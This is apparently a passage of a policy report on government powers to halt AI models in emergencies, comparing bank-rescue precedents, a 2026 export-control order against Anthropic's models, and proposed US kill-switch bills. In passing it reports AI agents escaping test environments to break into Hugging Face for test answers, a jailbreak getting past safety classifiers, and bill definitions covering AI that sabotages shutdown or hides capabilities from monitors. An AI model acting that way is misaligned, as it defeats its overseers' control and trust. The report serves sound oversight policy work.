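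Haste can also make a fault worse. While Knight Capital was losing money, its engineers suspected the new software and removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly. That set off the old function on those servers as well. A government order to return to the previous version would have had the same effect. An order to stop trading would have been safer, because it does not depend on a correct diagnosis.

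Depositors need to hear about a guarantee for it to stop a panic, but publishing details of an unfixed software flaw helps attackers. Secrecy can also do harm. During WannaCry, some British hospital trusts switched off their own systems as a precaution because central advice had not reached them in time. Releasing a fix is not enough either. Two months before the attack, Microsoft had released one for the flaw WannaCry used, but many organizations had not installed it. In the example of the three developers, the designated body would probably have to tell A, B and C privately first, then warn the public once most of them had a fix or had switched off the vulnerable function.

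The incentives to report trouble also differ. A bank that is short of cash has some reason to approach the authorities because they can lend to it, even if it would rather not be seen asking. An emergency order offers an AI developer nothing comparable and takes away a product and its income, so the developer has a reason to keep quiet. A reporting duty therefore matters more for AI than the financial model would suggest.

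### Where the contrast blurs

An attack on software can cause a shortage of money. *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2022) used data on payments between US banks to simulate an attack that left one large bank able to receive money but not send it. Other banks kept paying it and ran short of money. When the attack hit one of the five most active banks, it affected 38% of the network on average. If the other banks held on to their cash as a precaution, missed payments came to more than 2.5 times daily US GDP.

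These results depend on assumptions about how banks would behave on a day unlike any they have experienced. In *Cyber Runs*, Duffie and Younger (2019) found that the 12 large US institutions they studied held enough liquid assets to survive a fairly extreme run by their big creditors after an attack. They were more concerned about payments that a damaged bank could not process, and suggested keeping a simple substitute payment bank ready. In both studies, the central bank's money would help other banks, but engineers would still have to restore the attacked bank's systems.

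Trading halts are the financial tool that most resembles switching off a model. They work because the problem lies partly in traders' hurried reactions. In IFLR's *US market circuit breakers*, the president of the New York Stock Exchange says that a pause lets investors absorb information and understand what is happening. A faulty model, however, will have the same flaw when it restarts unless engineers correct it during the pause.

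The economist Danielsson gives further reasons for caution about shutdowns in *AI and financial stability* (2025). Financial companies may come to depend on AI so heavily that switching it off does more harm than leaving it on, and many interacting systems may be involved. Danielsson also thinks an AI system might anticipate a shutdown and adapt to it. Dependence on AI is already a problem outside finance. At Hugging Face, the defenders needed a working model to investigate the attack.

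Lending cannot save every bank either. Suppose the loans in the small example will bring in only 60, however long the bank waits. The bank is then insolvent, with 80 to cover debts of 100. If a central bank lends it money, some depositors can withdraw in full, but the loss still falls on somebody else. The Federal Reserve's emergency programs exclude insolvent borrowers for that reason. As with a software fault, someone has to find out what is wrong and deal with it.

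Silicon Valley Bank had both a panic and a real underlying weakness. Its depositors ran, as Diamond and Dybvig's model predicts, but they had good reason to worry. At the end of 2022 the bank had more than $15 billion of unrealized losses on securities it meant to hold to maturity, equal to 89% of its core capital. The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the failure on "a textbook case of mismanagement" and admitted that its own supervisors had not been forceful enough, though they had noticed the risk from unstable deposits as early as 2018. The run took a day, but the weakness behind it had existed for years, as is often true of software flaws.

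So besides reassuring people, the authorities removed the managers, let the shareholders lose their investment and moved the deposits to a temporary bank, which opened on Monday. For a large financial company, the FDIC expects the process to take nine months or longer, with the subsidiaries staying open in the meantime. A shared AI incident would require something much closer to this process than to emergency lending.

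AI may also make panics faster. Danielsson describes each trading system in a crisis as choosing whether to run or stay. The first to sell gets the best price and the last may go bankrupt, so systems that react quickly and in similar ways could shorten a crisis from days or weeks to minutes or hours. This forecast is based on reasoning rather than measurement, but it has some support: Ross and colleagues found that models from different companies make correlated trades.

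Danielsson proposes that central banks commit in advance to act when prices fall by a set amount. Trading systems that account for this would gain nothing by settling on strategies that profit only if prices fall further. But traders could exploit a badly designed trigger. If crises do become this fast, financial authorities, like a designated body for AI, will have too little time to meet and vote.

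### Which lessons carry over to AI?

The strongest lesson from financial panics is to settle in advance who decides. In March 2023 three agencies agreed on an expensive measure within about a day, partly because the law already specified which boards had to vote and who had the final word. The US council of financial regulators, which can recommend action but generally cannot order it (Congressional Research Service, *Financial Stability Oversight Council*, 2025), met only after the announcement. Chatham House likewise attributes the fast response to the 2008 crisis to institutions that already existed. Its comparison of just three crises is weak evidence for a general rule, but the events of 2023 support the same conclusion.

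The financial approval process requires two board votes and a decision by the Treasury Secretary. That is reasonable when the banks are shut until Monday, but it would be too slow for many software incidents, such as an attack that doubles every hour. The Federal Reserve's rule for absent Board members is a better precedent because it covers emergencies in which most of the people who should vote cannot be reached.

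Automatic triggers are harder to copy from financial markets. Exchanges can stop trading without a vote because everyone sees the same share index, updated throughout the day. Shared AI incidents have no such number. Financial losses become known late, and a developer like B may not have any yet. A confirmed test showing that one attack works on several companies' models would be a more useful trigger for a short pause, though a false alarm would still do some harm.

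Market halts are a good precedent for acting on many companies together. Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) notes that options exchanges typically stop trading when a market-wide halt in share trading begins. If they stayed open, traders could move there. Customers create the same problem when they switch from company A's model to company B's during an attack, and stopping the vulnerable function at both companies at the same time would likewise solve it.

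A plan is useful only if somebody has checked it before the emergency. Silicon Valley Bank filed its first plan for an orderly failure in December 2022, and the FDIC was still reviewing it when the bank closed three months later. FDIC staff had already found that it named no potential buyers and did not say how much cash the bank would need. Signature Bank's plan was not due until June 2023. The FDIC can now compare bids for a failed bank in hours instead of days, according to FindKnowDo's *FDIC Acting Chair Details Overhaul of Bank Resolution Framework*. A comparable plan from an AI developer would have to show which functions it can switch off separately, how long that takes and which customers cannot do without them.

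## What can governments already order AI developers to do?

The United States, the EU, the UK and China all have laws that officials could use to stop an AI model. Legislators wrote most of these laws for other purposes, such as keeping weapons technology from foreign armies or coping with floods and shortages. In June 2026 the US used one of them against Anthropic, which then withdrew its two newest models from all customers worldwide.

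| Power | Who decides | How fast | Whom it binds | Several developers at once? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export-control letter | Commerce Department | Same day | The company that receives it | Only with a letter to each |
| US International Emergency Economic Powers Act | President | Same day, once an emergency is declared | Anyone under US jurisdiction, in dealings with a foreign interest | Yes |
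| US Defense Production Act | President, through federal agencies | Days or longer | US businesses | Yes, mainly to secure supplies |
| US cybersecurity directive | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Within a day | Civilian federal agencies | Only as suppliers to those agencies |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Normally weeks or more, faster if urgent | Companies offering general-purpose models in the EU | With a decision for each |
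| UK Civil Contingencies Act | The King on ministers' advice, or a senior minister | Same day | People and companies in the UK | Yes |
| Chinese emergency and internet rules | State Council, local governments and regulators | No fixed time | Companies operating in China | Yes |

### The American export-control letter

US export controls cover software and technical knowledge as well as goods. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can notify a company, through a confidential "is informed" letter, that it now needs a license for a particular export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule normally requires. Commerce had used these letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

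The Commerce Department can decide on its own to send these letters. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a congressional committee in July that they do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review applications for export licenses. According to S&P Global (2026), no other agency reviewed the letter to Anthropic. This process is much faster than approving a bank rescue, but nobody outside Commerce has to agree that the facts justify the order.

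### The Mythos 5 and Fable 5 restrictions

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against hacking, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of organizations that defend computer networks could use it.

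The trouble began when researchers at Amazon, which has invested heavily in Anthropic and rents it computers, found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 past its safeguards. They used it to make the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon took these findings to the administration on Thursday evening, and that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

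Accounts of what happened on Friday, 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration had talked to Anthropic for hours early that day and failed to persuade it to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government telephoned at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and would say only that the threat was to national security. A source familiar with the company told Fortune (2026) that no warning had come before the call. The public record does not show which account is right. The difference matters because a company that had hours of discussion would have been much better able to propose a narrower fix.

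In the Axios timeline, the 90-minute telephone deadline is separate from the export-control letter, though some accounts treat it as the time Anthropic had to obey the letter. The telephone deadline would have run out at 2:30 p.m. Commerce's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and took effect immediately. Users lost access to Fable 5 at about 10 p.m., about a day after Amazon's report and less than five hours after the binding order, which is fast for a single developer with its models on its own service.

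The letter required a license before any foreign person could have access to either model, whether abroad or in the United States. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that the stated reason was fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. Although the letter did not order a shutdown, Anthropic could comply at once only by closing both models to everyone, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The rule also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and Rozenshtein warned that it might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

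This kind of order would work poorly in a shared AI incident. The order stopped the models completely only because Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality. If developer B could, it could obey the same order by cutting off foreigners and leaving its vulnerable agents running for every American customer.

### The objections

Anthropic complied but called the order a misunderstanding. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The company argued that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models if the law sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

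Some security specialists also thought the government had overreacted. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions any defender would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026).

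Rozenshtein quotes David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, giving the government's side. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak serious enough to make a cyber weapon work, that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the government had turned to export controls reluctantly, as a last resort. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

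Maldonado notes in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* that British hospitals, companies and researchers, who had no part in the dispute, were using Fable 5 when it became unavailable. She argues for a procedure like the one the software industry uses for security flaws, in which officials tell the company in confidence, give it a fixed time to repair the flaw, and escalate only if the repair fails. Even then, they could restrict one function or one group of users before ordering a general shutdown. This procedure would have suited the Fable 5 case, where nobody has shown that the jailbreak caused any harm, but it would be too slow if attackers were already using the flaw.

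### Why only one developer?

After two weeks of work with the government and Amazon, Anthropic reported that other models could do what Fable 5 had done in the Amazon report. It said three less capable models (its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7) could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had exposed none of the hacking ability that sets Mythos 5 apart.

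Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an interest in this result. But the claim is specific and names competitors' models, and anyone with the Amazon report could check it. The government has not published a rebuttal. According to Anthropic, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce office that tests advanced models, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

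If the danger was the output in the report, Commerce had as much reason to write to OpenAI as to Anthropic. Even if it had written to both, a Chinese model could still have done the same work. Maldonado therefore proposes requiring officials to show, before they restrict an American model, that the capability is not already available in open-weight or foreign models. If it is already available, the order does not improve security and pushes users towards models that no US authority can switch off.

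The administration gave Axios a different reason for singling out Anthropic, saying that no other model had reached the level of Mythos. On this view, the danger was what Fable 5 could do without its safeguards, and the jailbreak mattered because it suggested that someone might get past them. Anthropic's comparison does not disprove this, because weaker models can reproduce a minor result even if a better jailbreak would have unlocked abilities they lack. But the explanation fits less well with how the dispute ended. Anthropic trained a classifier to block the reported technique, and the underlying model went back on sale with the same abilities as before.

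Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* raises another possibility, that the administration was targeting Anthropic. They had been in conflict since February, when the Defense Department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. This shows hostility in the Defense Department, but the Commerce Department issued the letter, and nobody has produced evidence that it did so because of the conflict.

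In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four House members from both parties asked Commerce whether the capability was unique to one model, whether the department had tested all models against one standard, and whether it had sent or planned similar letters to other developers. Three days earlier, Rozenshtein had reported that the government had no plans to restrict comparable models. Under export law, Commerce could have restricted them by writing to several American companies on the same evening, but each letter would have needed its own justification.

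### How the controls ended

Commerce eased the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June it allowed a set of US organizations to use Mythos 5 again, while Fable 5 stayed unavailable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick credited Anthropic with addressing the risks. Maldonado says roughly 100 institutions were approved and argues that the arrangement proves narrower remedies had been available all along.

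On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. DW reports, citing a letter seen by Reuters, that Anthropic committed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable new models, staff to help test them, and computing power for joint research.

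The new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so customers are still somewhat worse off.

Lutnick's letter leaves open the possibility of new restrictions. In the passage Spencer Fane quotes, Commerce reserves the right to reconsider "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments." Spencer Fane's lawyers point out that the letter sets no criteria for new restrictions and binds no other developer. By contrast, a designated body facing a shared incident would need to publish conditions stating what A, B and C must fix before they may restart.

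### Is using a model an export?

The legal basis for the letter is uncertain. When a foreigner in the United States receives controlled technology, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country, but only if somebody "releases" the technology. Users of Fable 5 receive answers to their questions but never see the weights or the program.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it is a considerable stretch to call that a release. Commerce's earlier rules treat cloud computing as a service outside export controls, and in 2016 the department explained that potential access to technology does not by itself count as a release. Commerce could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. The essay counters that engineers can sometimes work backwards from finished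 software to the original code, but the rule on foreigners in the United States does not cover finished software.

Rozenshtein considers the framework at least plausible on its face. Export law defines technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and some of a model's answers might fit that definition, such as instructions for a cyber weapon. That would support controls on dangerous answers more easily than a ban on all use by foreigners. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that members doubted existing law covered it.

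Another difficulty is that the provision Commerce cited concerns military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, yet the order covered foreigners from every country. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

A power whose legal basis is doubtful can work once in an emergency. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it the same evening because refusal carried penalties. In a shared incident, the government would need several companies to obey at the same time, and one that expected to win in court might keep its model running. An order would be even harder to enforce against Developer C, because export rules generally do not cover software that its publisher has already made available to everyone.

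### Other American powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is the law behind most US sanctions. After declaring a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, the President can restrict dealings in which a foreign country or person has an interest. One presidential order could cover every American developer, and the Treasury already uses the law to stop companies from providing certain cloud services to Russia. The Harvard essay nonetheless rates it an even weaker basis than export controls for restricting Fable 5. Congress has barred using IEEPA against "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, and the existing emergency over foreign threats to information technology was aimed at imports. IEEPA would also do little about a flaw in American models that harmed American customers, unless the attackers were foreign.

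The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President make businesses put government orders ahead of their other work. Commerce's rules under the act also provide for directives that tell a company to stop making something or to use its facilities for another purpose. These rules exist to allocate scarce resources for national defense, so using them to halt a dangerous model would invite a challenge. The act is better suited to helping defenders during an incident. For example, officials could require cloud providers to give priority to investigators who need computing power, as Hugging Face did in July. President Biden's 2023 order also used the act to make developers report on their most powerful models, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Most of the act's powers lapse unless Congress renews them.

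CISA defends civilian government networks and can issue emergency directives within hours. In December 2020, after hackers had hidden malicious code in updates of SolarWinds' network software, CISA ordered federal agencies on a Sunday night to disconnect the affected products by noon the next day. In the example of the three developers, it could likewise order agencies to stop using A's and B's agents without first knowing which company was at fault. But these directives bind only civilian federal agencies, so A and B could keep serving hospitals, banks and everyone else.

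Anthropic's lawsuits over the supply-chain label illustrate a similar limit on the government's powers as a customer. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* reports that a federal appeals court let the Defense Department remove the company's products from its own systems. A district judge struck down a separate designation and Hegseth's instruction that military contractors stop doing business with Anthropic, finding that the department had violated the company's constitutional rights.

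The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, can investigate several developers at once. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes the agency's investigation of several leading AI companies, which began after the summer's break-ins and is expected to include demands for documents and testimony from executives. The agency can use such an investigation to find out what happened and possibly impose penalties, but the process takes months.

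### The unpublished review framework

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which told agencies to design a voluntary framework for examining new models. The director of the NSA decides which models have hacking skills advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may help choose who gets it early. The order states that its section on the framework does not authorize any mandatory license or permit for new models.

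The agencies had until 1 August to finish the framework. The White House said it was ready on time but would not disclose its contents, who had read it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

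As written, the framework gives nobody the power to stop a model, but developers may find it harder to refuse in practice. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites OpenAI, which released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on 26 June because the government had asked it to. The administration approved a broad launch in July. The center is a think tank and a strong critic of the administration, but its inference that a de facto licensing system exists is reasonable, since OpenAI received the request two weeks after Anthropic had lost its models. Kessler made much the same point for the government when he told Congress that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit a model's distribution if they do not follow the path in the executive order.

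That kind of pressure could work quickly on several companies at once, but it is less dependable than an order, as the NSA's reported request about cryptography research showed in December.

Later federal measures have been voluntary too. On 29 September six companies signed a one-page White House accord that commits them to internal controls and outside audits. Baker Botts notes that the accord has no formal means of enforcement and quotes the President calling it "morally binding". CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed at a meeting on 3 December to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by the end of January 2027. Federal agencies also published ten practices for handling incidents during training and testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists shutting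 down unwanted behavior and confirming containment before agents resume work among them. Following these practices would help a developer but isn't mandatory. Bills in Congress and California would create binding powers.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act gives the European Commission sole responsibility for enforcing its rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. These rules apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and its AI Office handles daily enforcement.

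In an ordinary case, the Commission would first ask the developer for documents. If they are not enough, or if it suspects a danger to the EU as a whole, it can examine the model and demand access to it, including the source code. A panel of independent scientists can prompt such an examination by issuing an alert. Article 93 then lets the Commission request that the developer comply with its legal duties, take measures to reduce a serious risk that the examination has found, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before the Commission makes such a request, the AI Office may hold talks with the developer, and the Commission can make any promises the developer makes in them binding.

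A developer that ignores a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any company with more than €500 million in turnover, so one with €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

The Act does not say how long any of this should take. Developers normally get at least ten working days to respond before a measure is imposed. The Commission can skip that step if the matter is too urgent, but it must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review its decision. Article 93 explicitly requires an examination only for the second kind of action, so the Commission could arguably restrict a model within days. It has had these powers for only four months, and how it would use them in an emergency is not yet known.

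A, B and C could all fall under the Act if they offer their models in the EU. The Commission could open three cases in parallel, but it would have to address each company separately. Publishing the weights would not exempt C if its model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk, which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 calculations. The Commission could tell C to take down its download page, but copies that people had already downloaded would remain.

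The first test may come soon. On 4 December 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, over their agents' break-ins. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) had described earlier questions from the Commission about how the companies test and contain their models, and reported that some lawyers consider such testing exempt.

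Their argument rests on Article 2 of the Act, which excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory. The break-ins reached the real world by accident, from what the companies believed were closed environments. The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires developers of the most powerful models to deal with serious risks from a model's development as well as from its use.

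The exemption also seems to apply more clearly to OpenAI's unreleased research model than to GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company had already begun releasing before the two models broke into Hugging Face. If the lawyers are right at least about unreleased models, the Commission could not have ordered OpenAI to stop the research model.

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI, with immediate effect, to stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. The order applied to one company in one country, and it depended on a breach of privacy law, which a security flaw might not involve.

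### The UK's Civil Contingencies Act

British ministers have a much broader power. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the King can make emergency regulations on their advice, and a senior minister can make them alone if going through the King would cause serious delay. The regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can, including prohibiting an activity or taking control of property. One regulation could require every developer and data centre in the country to switch off a function.

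An event must threaten serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security before ministers can make emergency regulations. Damage to human welfare includes loss of life, damage to property, and disruption of money, energy, communications or health services. The regulations must also be urgent, proportionate and necessary because existing law is too slow or too weak. Parliament must approve them within seven days of receiving them. Even if approved, they lapse after 30 days, though ministers can make new ones.

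The attack on A, B and C might not qualify at first, because $150 million of damage spread over many countries is a large commercial loss but hardly a national emergency. Ministers would have a much stronger case if the hijacked agents began to disrupt hospitals or payments, but by then the attack would have spread. Ministers have also been reluctant to use this power, and even during the Covid-19 pandemic they passed separate legislation instead.

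The regulations would also have limited reach in practice, because Britain can give orders to data centres on its territory but many of the models its people use run abroad. AISI has the technical knowledge but no power to give developers orders. Proposals before Parliament would create powers specific to AI.

### China's emergency planning

In February 2025 China's leadership issued a revised National Emergency Response Plan that covers AI safety along with more familiar risks such as epidemics and cyberattacks. The plan sets out who leads the response at each level of government, with the State Council, China's cabinet, at the top. It therefore establishes in general terms who takes charge, which the US has not done for AI. It does not specify what would count as an AI emergency or which functions developers would have to switch off.

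The power to give orders comes from other laws. The Cybersecurity Law allows temporary restrictions on network communications in a particular region during a major security incident, if the State Council decides on or approves them. Under the 2023 rules on generative AI, regulators can suspend a service if its provider refuses to correct a violation or if the violation is serious. They can also have access to foreign services blocked if those services break the rules. As in the EU, research is largely exempt from the 2023 rules because they cover only services offered to the public.

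Some evidence suggests that Chinese developers can disable a function together. During the national university entrance exams in June 2025, Bloomberg reported that several leading chatbots, including those of Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Moonshot, had stopped answering questions about photographs of test papers or switched off image recognition during exam hours. It is unclear whether a regulator ordered this or the companies agreed to it themselves. The companies also knew the exam dates long in advance, and would not have such notice of an attack.

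## What emergency orders would the proposed laws allow?

Two bills in the US Congress would let a cabinet secretary order an AI developer to stop or restrict a model immediately. Members of the House introduced both on 23 July 2026, and Congress has passed neither. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026, H.R. 9917) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security issue an order after an AI system has been involved in a serious incident. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026, H.R. 9925) would let the Secretary of Commerce issue one before anyone is harmed, if the model threatens to cause a catastrophe. Either power would have a firmer legal basis than the June letter to Anthropic, because Congress would have created it for AI models. But neither bill has a provision for incidents involving several developers.

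| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker | Secretary of Homeland Security, through the head of CISA, after consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | Secretary of Commerce, after consulting a new Under Secretary for AI Security |
| Trigger | A "covered incident" has occurred outside testing | A model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| Companies covered | Those that offer others a model whose computing would cost over $100 million, and that earned at least $500 million from it the year before | Any that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations |
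| Measures | Any proportionate action, such as blocking accounts, stopping inference or shutting the system down | Suspending or restricting development, deployment or internal use, wholly or in part |
| Duration | No limit stated | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 days for a final one, renewable |
| Review | Request to the Secretary within 48 hours; appeals court within 60 days | Hearing if the developer applies within 10 days; court review of final orders |
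| Penalties | Up to $20 million a day for violating an order | Up to $10 million per violation per day; up to 10 years in prison if willful |

### Orders after an incident

The AI Kill Switch Act lists four kinds of covered incident. In the first, an AI system sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down. In the second, it hides a capability, an intention or an action from the tools that monitor it. In the third, it does something its developer or operator did not intend and causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage. The fourth is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples include a system that changes its own safety restrictions or gains access to its own weights without permission.

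Only one of the four requires any damage, so an incident can qualify without reaching the $100 million threshold. Under a literal reading, the Secretary could act when an office agent obeys hidden text and posts an advertisement, because the agent is pursuing an unintended goal. The main limit is that an order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The advertisement might justify blocking one account, but it would hardly justify closing the service.

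Companies would have to maintain the technical means to stop inference, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary must also consider gentler steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. The part of the bill on emergency orders does not list these steps, but it uses the words "may include", so an order to disable web browsing would probably be lawful. Whether a company could obey it overnight would depend on what the rules had required it to build. The Secretary has 90 days to write those rules, but the emergency power has no waiting period, so the first order could reach a company before it has the technical means to obey it.

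A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it has complied. The department then checks compliance, for example by inspecting the site. The company can ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it must obey in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington. The bill sets no end date for orders and no conditions for restarting. A developer that had repaired its model could argue that the order was no longer proportionate, but it would have to persuade the Secretary or the court.

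The maximum fine of $20 million a day is about 15 times the average daily revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year, but only a little over a third of the daily revenue of one that earns $20 billion. A large developer could therefore afford to keep a profitable model running while it fought the order. Under the bill, a violation caused by a technical defect also does not count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This clause makes no exception for emergency orders, so a failure like that of OpenAI's automatic stop in September 2026 might not lead to a fine.

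### Would tests count?

The break-ins of 2026 began in tests, but the AI Kill Switch Act excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) therefore raises the question of whether the bill would cover an incident like the one at Hugging Face.

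The text defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and OpenAI's agents had left theirs when they reached the internet, so Homeland Security could argue that everything they did afterwards happened outside the test. OpenAI could answer that "other structured testing" does not have to take place in a controlled environment, and that the agents broke into Hugging Face to find the test's answers. OpenAI's reading is closer to the wording, although a court might be reluctant to treat another company's servers as part of a test. The same question applies to the cases at Irregular and AISI.

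The drafters probably did not have any of these cases in mind, because the text is dated 13 July, three days before the first became public.

Broadband Breakfast mentions a second obstacle, that the bill covers systems offered to third parties and one of OpenAI's models was unreleased. This obstacle looks weaker, because only the definition of a covered company requires offering a model to others. The definition of a covered system depends only on the cost of its computing. OpenAI could qualify as a company through its commercial models, and its research model could then count as a covered system if its training was expensive enough. A lawyer for the company would reply that the two definitions refer to the same model. Congress could settle both points by specifying that, for the purposes of the bill, a test ends when a model reaches systems whose owners have not agreed to take part.

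### Orders before a catastrophe

The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also do one of the following: help somebody make a biological, chemical, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon in a way that is not publicly available; carry out a cyberattack, or commit what would be theft, extortion, assault or murder if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

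The Secretary can act before $1 billion of damage occurs, because the test is what a model may do. A risk is imminent under the bill if it is "present or impending". This wording applies to the risk, so the harm itself may still be some way off. A model that creates a serious chance of a disaster next year arguably presents the risk today, though a court might instead give "imminent" its everyday meaning.

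The encryption weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic found show how the two triggers differ. Homeland Security could not have used the AI Kill Switch Act to halt the companies' research, because no AI system had misbehaved. Commerce could have tried to halt it under the FRONTIER Act, which lists help with a cyber weapon among its dangers and covers a developer's internal use of a model as well as its release. But Commerce would have had to call a catastrophe imminent just after the NSA had played down the immediate threat.

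The definition does not resolve the main dispute about Fable 5, in which Anthropic objected that rival models could do the same work. The bill counts help with a weapon only if that help is not publicly available, which favors a developer whose competitors sell the same thing. But a separate exclusion, for information that anyone can find, applies only if the information is available from "a source other than a foundation model" (a broadly trained, general-purpose model such as GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7). Commerce could therefore argue that an answer does not become harmless because three other models give it too. Commerce's reading makes more sense for a shared flaw, because otherwise each developer could escape an order by pointing to another developer with the same flaw.

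Some readers think the threshold is too high. An online essay, *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*, objects that the government would see a lot but could act only on large events. Developers would have to report a loss of control even if it harmed nobody, while an emergency order would require the prospect of a catastrophe. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification and supports the bill, also wants officials to have more ways to make companies close gaps early. The criticism is fair for minor faults but less convincing for a harmless escape that reveals a dangerous ability, because the Secretary could base an order on what the model might do next.

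### How a FRONTIER order would run

The Secretary would normally begin with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary judgement that the risk exists. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary explains in writing that there is no time. The order takes effect when officials deliver it.

An order can be quite narrow. The Commerce Department may restrict a model for certain users, purposes or channels, and may make the restriction depend on safeguards. For example, it could bar developer A from letting agents browse the web until A installs a filter for hidden instructions. Each order must state the criteria for lifting it. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets those criteria or the risk has passed.

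Unless Commerce decides otherwise, the order also covers modified versions of the model and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs. Without this rule, a developer could retrain a suspended model slightly and release it under another name.

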